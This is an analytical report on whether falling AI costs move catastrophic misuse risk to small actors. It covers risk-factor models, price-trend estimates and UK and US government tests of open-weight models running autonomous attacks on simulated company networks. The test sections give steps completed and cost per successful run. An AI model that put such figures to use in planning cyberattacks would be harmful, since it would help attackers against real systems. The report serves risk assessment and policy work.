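# Whether cheap, capable AI models move catastrophic misuse risk from the largest developers to small actors

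## What would count as a shift in misuse risk

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to do harm. Catastrophic misuse, its gravest form, is the use of AI to cause mass casualties or bring down systems a society depends on, such as its power supply. Concern about misuse has long centred on the few firms that train the strongest models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) gave the usual reason in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They argued that dangerous capabilities probably require high performance, so the developers that spend most on computing will encounter them first. They added that these capabilities would later spread as costs fell and more actors could afford them.

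That spread is under way, and the price of a given level of capability is falling fast. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models anyone can download trail the strongest commercial ones by four to eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the gap at less than a year. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Lopez Conte (2026) describes a growing risk that downloadable models reach malicious non-state groups while policy lags behind. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) note in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible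 concern.

The claim that misuse risk is moving from the largest developers to small actors has several parts, and some can be true while others are false. The claim as a whole may well be right, but evidence for one part is easily mistaken for evidence for the rest.

### The actors

Incumbents are the few firms that train and sell the strongest closed models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People who speak of the risk "at" these firms may mean that a customer uses the service to prepare an attack, or that an employee or intruder steals the model itself, after which the firm's safeguards no longer constrain its use. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres could not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

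Accidents with a firm's own agents, which are models that plan and act through software tools over many steps, do not count for or against a shift in misuse risk. If an agent damages another company's computers while pursuing a task that its operators set, nobody intended the harm, so it is not misuse. Bengio and colleagues class such events as malfunctions, separate from malicious use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.ai, draws a similar line between misuse and accidents. An accident at an incumbent shows how well the firm controls its systems, but it gives no evidence about where people who want to cause harm get their tools.

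The phrase "small actors" is just as loose, because it covers three groups. Newer developers, such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, train capable models with less money, revenue or staff than the incumbents. Deployers are firms and individuals that run a model someone else trained. Small attackers are individuals or groups without state backing who want to cause harm. The first two groups don't intend harm, but they matter because their decisions about release, screening and security determine what an attacker can access.

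Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four tiers: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means similar to an AI developer's. Running and modifying the largest downloadable models still takes a great deal of computing power and skill, which favors the higher tiers. But one competent team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

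*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a capstone project at Tsinghua University, describes an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The list is useful for checking vague claims that AI "empowers" attackers. A cheap model eases a shortage of money and, to some extent, of skill and knowledge. It does much less for a group that lacks a laboratory, discipline or patience.

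State-backed groups, which work for a government or with its support, are neither large developers nor small actors. They already have money and expertise, and they can use whichever model suits them. If a government's hackers choose a cheap downloadable model, that shows the model is useful, but it is poor evidence that people without government support could do the same.

How an attacker gets the capability also determines whether the risk counts as running through incumbents or through small actors. A lone extremist who gets help through a paid account with an incumbent adds to the incumbents' side, while the same person running a downloaded model at home adds to the small actors' side. This holds even if an incumbent published the model, as OpenAI did with two models in August 2025, because no developer can control a copy on a stranger's computer.

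### Closed models, open-weight models and marginal risk

Users can reach a closed model only through a service its developer controls. An open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that "open source" is usually the wrong name for such models, because most releases leave out the training data or full code needed to rebuild them from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, since the weights are enough to repurpose a model. The paper also points out that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish.

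*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run them locally, the developer's inability to withdraw them, and its inability to monitor their use. Even a model that is free to download costs money to run on a task, and this inference cost can be large for agents that work for hours. When inference cost falls, more actors can afford a given capability, and those who already had it get more for the same money.

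Kapoor and colleagues argued that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what closed models and other existing tools already make possible. A model that recites facts about a pathogen adds no risk if those facts are already in an encyclopaedia, even if the output looks alarming. In their six-step framework, an analyst names the threat and the attacker, sets out the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added harm, asks how easily new defences could meet it, and states the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete.

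Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for sexual images altered without the subject's consent. Their judgment about software flaws could change, because it concerned the models of early 2024 and assumed, as they acknowledged, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers had.

Assessments of marginal risk can also miss a gradual shift. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases over successive releases can add up to a large one, even when each looks acceptable, and Tse and colleagues repeat the point. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over what was already available, the risk after the tenth is 63% higher than at the start. No single comparison shows this total because the baseline rises with each release. Zhang adds that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is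 often hard to establish, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open-weight over closed models as unclear.

Despite these objections, some comparison is still needed to tell a dangerous model from a merely fluent one, but it has to fit the question. A developer deciding whether to publish a model can reasonably ask what it adds to those already in circulation. Someone asking whether risk has shifted over several years needs a fixed starting date and should count everything that has come out since.

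### Four factors

For a single kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is a product of four terms:

risk = number of actors × chance that each tries × chance of success × scale of harm

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same breakdown, with attempts per actor per year as the second term. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) combines the first two terms into a single rate of attempts. Because the terms are multiplied, modest changes compound. If the number of attackers doubles and their chance of success rises by half, the risk triples. A term close to zero also keeps the whole product low.

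Cheap models most clearly increase the number of actors, since people who could not afford a capable agent now can. They also raise the chance of success, because an attacker with a fixed budget gets a better model or more attempts. Their effect on the chance that each person tries is less certain. A low price may tempt some who would not otherwise have bothered, but it does not make people want to kill. Analysts writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point observe that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated novelties, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. That preference counts against AI while it is still a novelty, but falling prices and simpler software would make it the kind of tool terrorists prefer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts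 opportunistic use with cumulative rather than revolutionary effects.

Cheap models change the scale of harm less directly than they change the other terms. For catastrophic terrorism, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* puts severity at a limited level for now, since a group that plans an attack with AI's help still faces serious practical obstacles when it tries to act. If so, a large rise in the other terms could produce much more crime without causing a catastrophe.

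It is also sounder to multiply the number of actors by their chances of trying and succeeding separately for each class of actor, then add the results, than to multiply averages, because the people a price cut brings in differ from those who already had access. Suppose 1,000 people can use some capability and a lower price raises the number to 10,000, but the newcomers are a fifth as likely to try to misuse it and half as likely to succeed. Each newcomer then adds a tenth as much risk as an original user, so the total rises to 1.9 times its original level, not ten times.

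Murray and colleagues come closest to quantifying this. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and estimated how AI changed each risk factor. The AI models of the time raised expected losses in seven of the nine. No single factor drove the increase in every case, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. We would expect it to do so if capability were going mainly to small actors.

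The result deserves some weight but not much. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller businesses, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. Where the two could be compared, the humans expected much larger increases. Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them. They also measured dollar losses, which are very different from mass casualties.

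### Share, transfer and addition

Whether risk has shifted depends on what "shift" means, as an invented example shows. Suppose the yearly risk that runs through incumbents is 1.0 in some arbitrary unit and the risk that runs through small actors is 0.1, which is 9% of the total of 1.1. If cheap models raise the small actors' risk to 0.5 and the incumbents' risk does not change, the small actors' share rises to 33% and the total rises to 1.5, although no risk has moved away from the incumbents. The table compares this case with three others that start from the same point.

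| What happens | Through incumbents | Through small actors | Total | Small actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| Small actors gain capability, incumbents unchanged | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Attackers leave the incumbents' services for other models | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 45% |
| Incumbents tighten safeguards, nobody moves elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 33% |
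| Both parts grow fivefold | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 9% |

A shift in share means only that small actors account for more of the total risk. A transfer means that risk has moved from one side to the other, as when attackers whom an incumbent has banned carry on with a downloaded model. An addition is new risk on top of the old. A 33% share appears in one row where total risk has risen by more than a third and in another where it has fallen by nearly three quarters. In the last row, the share has not changed, but total risk is five times as great. A government therefore cannot judge from the share alone whether its citizens are in more danger.

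If misuse risk had only moved from the largest developers to small actors, regulators could shift their attention to newer developers and hosting companies. But they need to watch both groups if small actors have added to the total risk, and rules for the largest firms are then as necessary as before. Even a transfer that leaves the total unchanged can make the public worse off over time, because when an attacker moves from a monitored service to a private copy of a model, the developer loses the chance to spot the next attempt.

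The strong form of the claim, that cheap models add catastrophic risk through small actors, requires five premises to be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five would hold is about one in three.

1. Capability gets cheap. The capability has to be one that matters for a catastrophic attack. A falling price for summarising documents proves little about it.
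2. Small actors obtain it. People who want to do harm must be able to run a capable model, or find someone who will run it for them, and get past whatever safeguards it has.
3. Oversight does not follow it. If newer developers, hosting companies and deployers could see and stop misuse as well as the incumbents can, wider access would carry much less extra risk.
4. Defences do not catch up. Closed models usually reach a capability first, which gives defenders some months of preparation time before an open-weight model matches it. The premise fails if they use those months well.
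5. The harm can reach catastrophic scale. More fraud, more ransomware and more stolen data would be a serious addition to misuse risk, but they would not amount to catastrophic misuse unless the same attackers could also cause mass casualties or bring down essential systems.

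## The falling price of a fixed level of capability

The premise that capability gets cheap has more data behind it than the other four. Several groups track the cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. Their estimates of how much this cost falls each year range from less than twofold to several hundredfold, mostly because the groups define price differently and track different models.

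### How fast prices fall

The best-known recent figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) follows five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, a result that costs $100 at the start of a year costs $53 after three months and about $8 after twelve, a 13-fold fall.

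The rate of decline varies considerably around the average. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report yearly price falls of 7 to 10-fold on game puzzles and 16 to 19-fold on mathematics. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. They drop 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) at first, but only 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. The decline is not always smooth. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little from 2025 into 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of that year.

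Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, which they revised in March 2026, found a slower fall of 5 to 10-fold a year. They counted the tokens, the word fragments by which services bill, that each model used on a benchmark, and multiplied them by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The prices ran from April 2024 to November 2025. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted a line to the rest:

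log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

The equation puts scores on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The term c gives the yearly change in price among models with equal scores. The estimated fall was 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. It was 4.7-fold on a software-repair test, but that estimate uses 13 data points, and its margin of error includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

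Gundlach and colleagues estimated the contribution of better algorithms by looking only at open-weight models. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them and largely remove the effect of changes in developers' profit margins. Among these models, the price of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper chips account for roughly 1.4-fold of that, which leaves a little over threefold for algorithms, including better training data and more efficient model designs. An attacker who rents access benefits from the whole price drop, including any part due to thinner margins, while one who runs an open-weight model on a machine already paid for gets only the threefold gain.

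Older and much larger figures still circulate. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. Matching GPT-4's score on the science exam cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. These figures are best read as a record of the past, because they include the first years of a new market, and Epoch AI itself doubted that the fastest falls would persist. They also measure the price per token, which makes newer models look cheaper than they are, because a model that reasons at length can have a lower price per token and still cost more per question. Gundlach and colleagues give both points, along with their larger sample of models, as reasons for their lower estimate.

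The choice of trend line can affect the estimated fall in price more than any other factor. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, fitted the data from one coding benchmark in three ways and got halving times of about 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months. At those rates, costs would fall roughly 30-fold, 360-fold and 3,200-fold in a year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured a different quantity, the price per token at constant quality across the whole market, and found a far slower decline of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. It used a price index like those statistics offices build for computers. Individual models hardly changed in price, and the decline came from new models that offered more capability for similar money. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but the data for that covered only 14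 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the cheapest at each capability level, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

An attacker can choose the cheapest model that is adequate, so its price matters more for misuse than the market average. That is a reason to prefer the estimated price decline of 5 to 13-fold a year to Zhu's 40%, provided the attacker knows which cheap model is adequate. Test scores are an uncertain guide to that.

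### The science exam

The most striking price drop is much larger than any of these averages. By Roodman and Bye's estimate, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. At 13-fold a year the price would have fallen only about 47-fold, to 0.6 cents. (A separate list from Epoch AI dates o3 to April 2025, which would make the drop steeper still.)

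Timing is part of the explanation. The example starts with a strong new model, when prices fall fastest. A 75-fold annual drop sustained for 18 months would cut the price 650-fold. The example also compares one expensive model with one very cheap one, whereas a trend line averages over many. OpenAI's engineering may also have helped. *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%*, from the newsletter Latent Space, describes how OpenAI used GPT-5.6 to make its own operation more efficient.

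Newer models may also have seen the exam questions in their training data. A small model can then score well without the skill that the exam was meant to measure, so the price of the score falls faster than the price of the skill. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones and found patterns consistent with such leakage in six. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of models, but it cut the estimated price decline sharply under two of three statistical treatments. The 725-fold figure shows how quickly the price of one particular score can fall, but it is a poor basis for forecasting the cost of an attack.

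### Who gains when prices fall

Lower costs help large and small spenders alike, and Pilz and colleagues worked out what this does to the order in which they reach a capability. Their model concerns the cost of training AI, but much of its logic carries over to the cost of running it. Performance depends on spending in two steps:

p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))

Here i is the money spent on computing, f<sub>h</sub> converts money into computing operations, and f<sub>a</sub> converts operations into performance, p. Better chips raise f<sub>h</sub> and better algorithms raise f<sub>a</sub>. As chips and algorithms improve, a fixed level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed sum also buys more performance, which they call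 the performance effect.

A hypothetical example shows how the two effects work together. Suppose three developers spend $100 million, $1 million and $10,000 on training, and each dollar goes ten times further every year. If the largest spender reaches a dangerous capability today, the middle one reaches it in two years and the smallest in four. By then the largest spender's money goes 10,000 times as far as it does today, so its newest model is well past the level the smallest has just reached.

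This is why Pilz and colleagues expect large spenders to be the first to encounter new capabilities, including dangerous ones. The lead could be wider than the example suggests, because the largest firms also raise their budgets faster and keep some of their algorithmic advances secret. But publishing a model's weights removes the wait for everyone else, since they no longer have to pay for the training.

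In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) takes some comfort from the performance effect. He argues that the "open-model threat" is smaller than it appears because the leading models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. This makes sense if the threat is that open models will take the leading firms' customers. It is much less reassuring about misuse, because a cheaper closed model does not stop an attacker who prefers a private copy of an open one.

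Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep their advantage unless performance approaches a ceiling or returns to extra computing diminish quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and Neil Thompson argue in a working paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, that diminishing returns will close most of the gap. In their simulation, described in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026), two developers each start with a training budget of $1,000. One multiplies its budget by 3.6 every year and the other never raises it, but both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The first pulls ahead for some years, and then the gap narrows.

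The reason lies in how models improve with computing. Researchers measure a language model's errors in predicting text by a number called loss, which falls roughly as follows:

loss = floor + k / C<sup>a</sup>

C is the effective amount of computing, after allowing for better algorithms, and k and a are positive constants. The leader's loss cannot go below the floor, however much it spends, so its lead cannot exceed the cheap model's distance from the floor. That distance keeps shrinking as chips and algorithms improve.

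The argument is weakest where it infers capability from loss. A small difference in loss could separate a model that can complete an attack from one that cannot, and Pilz and colleagues note that abilities sometimes appear abruptly. The MIT brief acknowledges that cheap models may seem to catch up on an exam only because scores cannot exceed 100%. It adds that the argument could fail if models learn skills beyond those in human writing, and that small differences can have large effects in contests between adversaries. Computer security is such a contest. Market evidence is mixed. In Gundlach and colleagues' data for November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and middling cost, while closed models mostly had the highest scores.

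The disagreement over whether the leading developers will stay ahead matters less for small attackers than for defenders. On either account, a capability that only the largest firms have today becomes affordable later, and an attacker who needs only that capability gains nothing from having the best model. If the leaders stay ahead, defenders can use stronger models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with cheaper ones. If capabilities converge, defenders lose that advantage, although a large firm could still run far more copies of a model than a small attacker could.

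### What $10,000 buys

Government cyber tests directly measure what it costs to run an agent on a difficult task. Suppose one run costs $85 today, so $10,000 pays for 117 runs. If the price falls 13-fold a year, a run will cost about $6.50 after one year and $0.50 after two. The table compares this with slower price falls.

| Yearly fall in price | Cost of a run after one year | Runs for $10,000 | Cost of a run after two years | Runs for $10,000 |
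|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman) | $6.54 | 1,529 | $0.50 | 19,882 |
| 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure) | $8.50 | 1,176 | $0.85 | 11,764 |
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure) | $17.00 | 588 | $3.40 | 2,941 |
| 40% (Zhu, price per token) | $51.00 | 196 | $30.60 | 326 |

The number of runs matters because an attacker may need only one of them to work. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a task at which the agent succeeds once in a thousand tries, the attacker's chance of success is 11% with 117 runs, 78% with 1,529, and close to certainty with 19,882. Even if the price falls only fivefold a year, the chance reaches 95% after two years. In this example, the chance of success, one of the four factors in misuse risk, rises about ninefold without any improvement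 in the model.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Cost-of-Pass*. The cost-of-pass is the expected cost of getting one correct solution, including the cost of failed attempts. When attempts are independent, it equals the cost of a run divided by its chance of success. For the agent above, that is $85,000 today, about $6,500 after a year and $500 after two.

But real attempts are rarely independent. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail at the same step 20,000 times. Repetition also helps only when the attacker can tell a success from a failure, and every attempt against a live system gives its owner a chance to notice. Repetition therefore suits computer work whose results the attacker can check in private, and is of little use where each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

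Erol and colleagues also found that two common ways of spending more on an answer rarely justified their cost: taking a majority vote among several attempts, and having a model revise its own work. This is weaker evidence against the value of repeated attacks than it looks. A majority vote helps choose an answer when nobody knows which one is right, but an attacker who can see that an attempt has worked doesn't need one.

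### Where costs stay high

The price of an existing capability falls over time, but the newest capability often costs more than the last. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They explain that if the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much computing, it costs ten times as much. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on a set of abstract puzzles.

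The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the burden of inference costs will last. He thinks training by trial and error helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which someone then has to pay for on every run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast and that there is little data on this kind of training. The two positions are compatible, because last year's best capability can be cheap for a small attacker who cannot afford this year's.

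Open-weight models also have a hardware cost. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A top consumer graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes and Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, holds 141, so the model needs eight H200s. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, so the machine would cost well over $100,000. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the memory, usually with some loss of quality.

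An attacker without that sort of money can pay a hosting company to run the model. This is cheap because the host shares its chips among many customers, but the host could notice misuse. The attacker could instead run a smaller model privately on a home computer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less on several general tests. The main drawback of running a model privately is therefore lower capability, or a wait of some months for small models to catch up, rather than expense.

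Benchmark questions come ready to answer, so benchmark prices also leave out most of the work around a run. In an attack, somebody has to choose a target, connect the agent to the right tools, notice when it gets stuck and judge whether it has succeeded. High benchmark scores don't guarantee that a model can do this work alone. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two that rank highest on its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

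Human work of this kind sets a minimum cost for each run. If every $85 run also needs $50 of human labor, its full cost is $135 today, about $57 after a year and just over $50 after two. Over those two years the model becomes 169 times cheaper, but the attacker's total cost falls by less than two thirds, and $10,000 pays for 198 runs rather than the 19,882 it would buy if no labor were needed. Agents that need less supervision would lower this minimum, so progress in autonomy could matter more to a small attacker than another price cut.

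Suppose an expert uses the strongest closed model to find a serious weakness in a widely used security system, and running the model for this work costs $100,000. A state or a well-funded criminal group could already afford that, but most individuals could not.

How long an attacker with less money would have to wait depends on the gap between price and budget:

years of waiting = log(price today / budget) / log(yearly fall)

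The expert's $100,000 cost would fall to $10,000 in about 11 months if prices fell 13-fold a year, and in about 17 months if they fell fivefold. Both figures assume that the attacker can get access to a model as capable as the expert's, and that prices for rare research skills fall as fast as prices for exam answers. The $100,000 excludes the expert's own time and knowledge, which an amateur would still have to find elsewhere.

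## British and American tests of open-weight models

An attacker's wait for a private copy of a strong model depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Two government bodies measure this lag, and their estimates for 2026 range from about four to eight months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrated on hacking in its 2026 tests of open-weight models, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests programming, science and mathematics. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and the newest notices from its parent agency, NIST, call it CAISSI.

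### How the institutes measure the lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses two kinds of test. The short tests are 70 self-contained problems in areas such as finding software flaws, working out what a program does without its source code, and cryptography. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security background, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten, and 8 need more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each problem and can use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then finds the closed model with the most similar results and counts the months between the two release dates.

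For the long tests, AISI places an agent inside a simulated computer network and leaves it to attack on its own. The best-known network, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each and averages the number of steps it completes. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops at step 16 has done well under half the work.

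CAISI combines many benchmarks into a single score, using a method from exam design called item response theory. When many students answer the same questions, a statistician can estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students. If model i has ability θ<sub>i</sub> and task j has difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, then

chance that model i solves task j = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

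On CAISI's published scale, a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds by ten. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

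The formula gives each model a single ability score across all subjects, which fits poorly when a model is good at some and weak at others. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, CAISI estimated its score at 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains, so the overall score also reflects many skills that an attacker doesn't need.

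### Results from late 2025 to December 2026

In December 2025, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but it did worse than the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks that require an agent. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, it scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

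DeepSeek V4 Pro came next, in April 2026. CAISI put it about eight months behind the leading US models overall, because its results resembled those of GPT-5 from August 2025. DeepSeek had reported results level with those of closed models only about two months old. The difference is more likely to come from the choice of tests than from a faulty set-up, because CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before it saw any results. Some of the tests are not public, so their answers are less likely to have been in the training data.

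AISI found a shorter lag on hacking. On its short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at all four levels of difficulty. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months, but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, and that it was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, across all subjects.

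The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. A few months earlier, no model had done so. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that the first were Anthropic's Mythos Preview, in three of ten runs, and GPT-5.5, in two. By the time of the K3 test, the best closed models completed it in six or seven of ten runs.

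K3 did much worse at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets with each. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. The most severe outcome, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the top US models averaged 20.

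Z.ai narrowed this gap in August with GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model was strong at building complete exploits unaided, an ability Mythos Preview had been the first to show, in the spring. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so their judgment needs outside support. Some comes from a September CAISI assessment, cited in their paper, that rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security firm Irregular also tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. It completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

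Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. In the latest test, reported on 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these networks, "Doing Life", which represents a small company with standard protections such as antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro completed all 23 steps in three of ten runs, and Mythos 5 did so in two. In a harder version, where the agent starts outside the network without a password, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten runs and Mythos 5 never did.

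Those small differences don't show that K3.1 Pro is the better model. If Mythos 5 could complete the harder version 10% of the time, it would still fail ten runs in a row about 35% of the time. Both models also failed all 12 of their runs on a third network, "Zero Energy", which security reviewers knew of no way to break into. A few days earlier, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's newest models had beaten that network.

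K3.1 Pro achieved this match even though Moonshot had cut back its offensive abilities before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the cut as a reduced ability to write working exploits. AISI did not test exploit development in December, so K3.1 Pro may trail Mythos 5 by more in that skill than in moving through a network.

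### What the runs cost

AISI also found that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. DeepSeek's pricing makes the V4 Pro figure plausible, because an agent rereads its own history at every step and DeepSeek charges very little for text that its servers have recently processed. CAISI listed that rate in May as $0.0145 per million tokens, or $1.45 per 100 million.

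A low price per run is of little use if the model cannot finish the task. At $1.19 each, $10,000 buys about 8,400 runs, but V4 Pro never finished The Last Ones in AISI's tests. It is fairer to compare costs on tasks that both models always solve. On these, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

CAISI found a far smaller saving because it compared V4 Pro with a cheap US model, GPT-5.4 mini, which had a similar overall score. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across seven benchmarks. Much of the saving in AISI's figures therefore comes from replacing an expensive flagship model, and switching to a small closed model would save some of that money too.

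The most useful figure for an attacker is the cost per success. Each of K3.1 Pro's successful runs cost about $42, according to Faisal. If failed runs cost the same, the expected cost of one success is $140 on Doing Life, where three runs in ten succeeded, and $420 on the harder version. These figures are rough because they come from very few runs, but most small attackers could afford even several times as much.

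### Why the estimates disagree

The table lists the main estimates. The lag is the time between the release of the open-weight model and the release of the closed model it most resembled.

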